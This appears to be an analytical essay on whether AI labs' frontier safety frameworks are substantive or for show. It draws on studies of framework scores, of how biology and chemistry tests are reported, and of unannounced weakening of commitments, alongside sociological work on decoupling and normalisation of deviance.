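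A lab would be decoupling if it published danger thresholds and ran the tests, but ignored the results when deciding whether to release a model. Judging by public documents, xAI comes closest. Its system card for Grok 4.1 gives test results but no risk level under its own framework, and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a deployment decision. This assessment may be too harsh, since xAI's framework did at one point make deployment depend on how many restricted questions the model answered, and the company may have assigned a risk level privately.

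The other four labs with biology tests stated what their results meant under their frameworks. Meta, for example, judged Muse Spark to be high-risk in biology and chemistry without safeguards, and moderate-risk or lower with them.

Decoupling should be more common among late adopters if organisations' reasons for adopting a practice change as it spreads. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested this idea in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), a study of how American cities adopted civil service reform from 1880 to 1935. Under the reform, cities hired officials on merit rather than political connections.

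Cities adopted the reform quickly in states that required it and slowly elsewhere. In the states that didn't require it, a city's characteristics, such as the make-up of its population, predicted whether it would adopt at first, but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters had problems the reform could solve, while late adopters were conforming to what people had come to expect of a city government.

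This conclusion depends partly on not finding a link between cities' characteristics and late adoption. The cities that hadn't yet adopted may have been too alike by then for such a link to show. Reform may also have become easier once other cities had worked out how to do it, which could have given late adopters practical reasons too.

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to study what form of total quality management they adopted. Total quality management is a set of methods for improving how an organisation works. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy instead.

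Early on, hospitals with more ties to other adopters were more likely to customise the methods, but later they were more likely to conform. If labs behave like hospitals, a lab that copied a practice closely may still have had contact with the labs it copied.

The history of safety frameworks partly fits the two-stage pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published first, and they had the most obvious use for danger thresholds because they were building some of the most capable models. NVIDIA and Cohere published later and were less concerned with catastrophe. But the companies that published around February 2025 faced a deadline, so they are more like the cities in states that required reform than like late volunteers, and we can't learn much from them about why late volunteers adopt.

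### Do later frameworks promise less?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, the first company to publish a framework, scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, one of the last, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

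The highest and lowest scores fit the idea that late adopters do less, but two companies are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic had also revised its framework several times by then, so its score may be due as much to practice as to an early start.

By METR's count of nine common elements, members of the Frontier Model Forum had nearly complete frameworks whether they published early or late. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published late, in February 2025, but together they lacked at most one element. Forum membership, with whatever resources and concerns go with it, therefore predicts a fuller framework better than an early publication date does.

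The frameworks that companies published in February 2025 had between four elements (Cohere) and nine (G42). If the companies had all taken the standard version, their frameworks should have been very similar, so this doesn't look like the late conformity that Westphal and his colleagues found in hospitals either.

Stelling and colleagues also compared the median score in each area with the score a company would get by combining the best practices of all twelve.

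| Area | Best practices combined | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is largest in governance, where copying should be easiest. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company doesn't need unwritten technical skill to appoint such an executive, and it can read in Anthropic's framework how a rival did so.

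These results are evidence against the idea that a practice will spread if other labs can see it and it takes little know-how. Cost isn't an obvious obstacle either, since an auditor costs little compared with a training run. More likely, executives have little wish to copy the use of independent officers and auditors because those people can delay or block a release. If so, the spread of a practice may depend as much on whether it limits the people who would adopt it as on whether they can see it.

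Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies' documents contained a commitment, not how good it was. They warn that the documents may not reflect what companies do.

### Reporting the same test in different ways

Reed and colleagues studied the reporting of biology and chemistry tests more closely. They compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for what such reports should contain. Two of the three researchers usually scored the reporting of each test independently, and then all three discussed the disagreements. They also gave the labs' safety teams a chance to object.

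At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single test met nearly that many. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran a version of VCT. Google DeepMind reported the margin of error but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' scores but not the margin of error. If each lab had copied the others' reporting as well as the test, all three would have included both.

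The format of the test also mattered. OpenAI had asked o3 to pick one correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version therefore didn't show an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring published advice.

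None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No lab gave an example question, described in full how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said clearly what results would have changed its conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, so the labs couldn't have been following it. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse.

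Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer reports, but Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. By June 2026, OpenAI was stating how many attempts GPT-5.5 had at hacking challenges and comparing its biology results with those of experts with PhDs. Meta had also published a long safety report for Muse Spark, with details of the software and number of attempts used.

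In a broader set of benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues found in 2026 that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, though most of these are unrelated to biological weapons. Decision rules are also still missing. Anthropic, for example, did not state its biology cut-off for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### What labs change after adopting a framework

If labs write frameworks partly for show, we would expect them to advertise the promises they add and say less about the ones they loosen. Zhu tested this by tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

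Some changes fell in between. A developer might say that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive without saying which ones. Zhu therefore calculated two rates:

strict rate = (unannounced + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = unannounced changes / all material changes

Eight revisions came with an account that could be scored this way. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were unannounced and 134 partly announced. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%. The table covers the latest of these revisions for each developer.

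| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second version | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
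| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic did better than the table suggests, because for five other revisions it published a marked-up copy that displayed every change. But it didn't do so for version 3.0, its largest revision, which made its promise to pause depend on having a significant lead.

Under the strict standard, developers failed to fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that in a large organisation, the people who write the summary may not know about every change, though this would not explain why they miss more of the unflattering ones. The second is decoupling, which would explain both the omissions and why more of them are unflattering.

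Zhu also accepts a more innocent possibility, that the people who write a summary may simply be keener to describe the new measures they worked on. The difference itself is uncertain too. The usual statistical test gives p = 0.022, but it treats the changes as independent when they come from only eight revisions. The difference went in the same direction in seven of the eight, though it was tiny in some of them. If either direction were equally likely, that would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time.

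Zhu's figure of 75% for changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment (230 of 306) excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to about 48%. Meta's revision, for example, loosened 11 commitments but added 57. Neither percentage is weighted by importance, so in the 48% figure a new promise to update a web page counts as much as a lost promise to pause development.

No human other than Zhu checked the coding, which is the study's most serious limitation. Claude models made the first pass and the repeat passes, and Zhu settled the disputes using a codebook he had written. Two other Claude models then coded a sample. The hardest question was whether a change had been announced fully, partly or not at all. On that question, their agreement with the final codes was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for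 even tentative conclusions.

Their disagreements barely affected the totals. In the sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% under the two models' codes, against 58% under the final codes, and most changes still weakened a commitment. But the two models may miss the same things as the models that did the original coding. They also come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. An independent human coder could check this using the materials Zhu has released.

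The study also can't show that any lab's testing got worse, because it covers only documents. A lab may continue a practice after deleting its promise to do it, and may also drop a practice without changing the document.

### Adaptation or dilution?

A lab that changes a borrowed practice may be improving it. The early hospitals became more efficient by tailoring quality management to their needs. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA is probably a better test than the multiple-choice original, since a model can't guess from the options, and Reed and colleagues praised how clearly OpenAI had explained the change. The first frameworks covered models that nobody had built yet, so they were bound to contain some mistakes, and an honest lab would have dropped some commitments.

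In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain how a series of reasonable-looking changes could still end badly. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly seen erosion in its rocket seals. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. AI developers have no mature safety standard, so common industry practice becomes the baseline. If every lab loosens a test slightly, none will appear to have fallen behind the others.

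Unlike decoupling, drift doesn't require anyone to pretend, because everyone involved may believe that the tests are adequate. But the argument is based on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all of which ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. Many organisations may have made similar small changes without harm.

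The most direct way to tell adaptation from dilution is to run the old and new versions of a test on the same models. SecureBio did almost exactly this with o1 and o3, and the version OpenAI had used was worse at telling the models apart. A new version is more likely to be an improvement if it distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones at least as well as the old one. Comparing both versions with the results of human uplift trials would be better still, since those trials come closer to measuring real danger, but the lack of trials on current flagship models makes this difficult.

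This method doesn't work for a decision rule, which has no score. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that sped up research "substantially", for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The old figure may have been arbitrary, but outsiders could argue about whether a model had reached it. If the company has a more precise private rule, an auditor could confirm that without publishing the rule.

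The timing of a rule change is also evidence of why a lab made it. A lab that loosens a rule shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it has an obvious motive. The claim that a change is an improvement is more credible if the lab explained the change before testing the model, or if the new rule is more demanding. Whether changes loosen or tighten the rules is weaker evidence, since even honest corrections would mostly loosen rules that had started out too strict.

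It also matters whether a lab's version of a practice ever changes what the lab does. SecureBio's DNA-screening test, for example, led OpenAI to replace an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a lab runs a test on many models and never changes a decision because of it, the models may all have been safe, or the lab may be running the test for show. Outsiders would probably need the lab's internal records to tell which.
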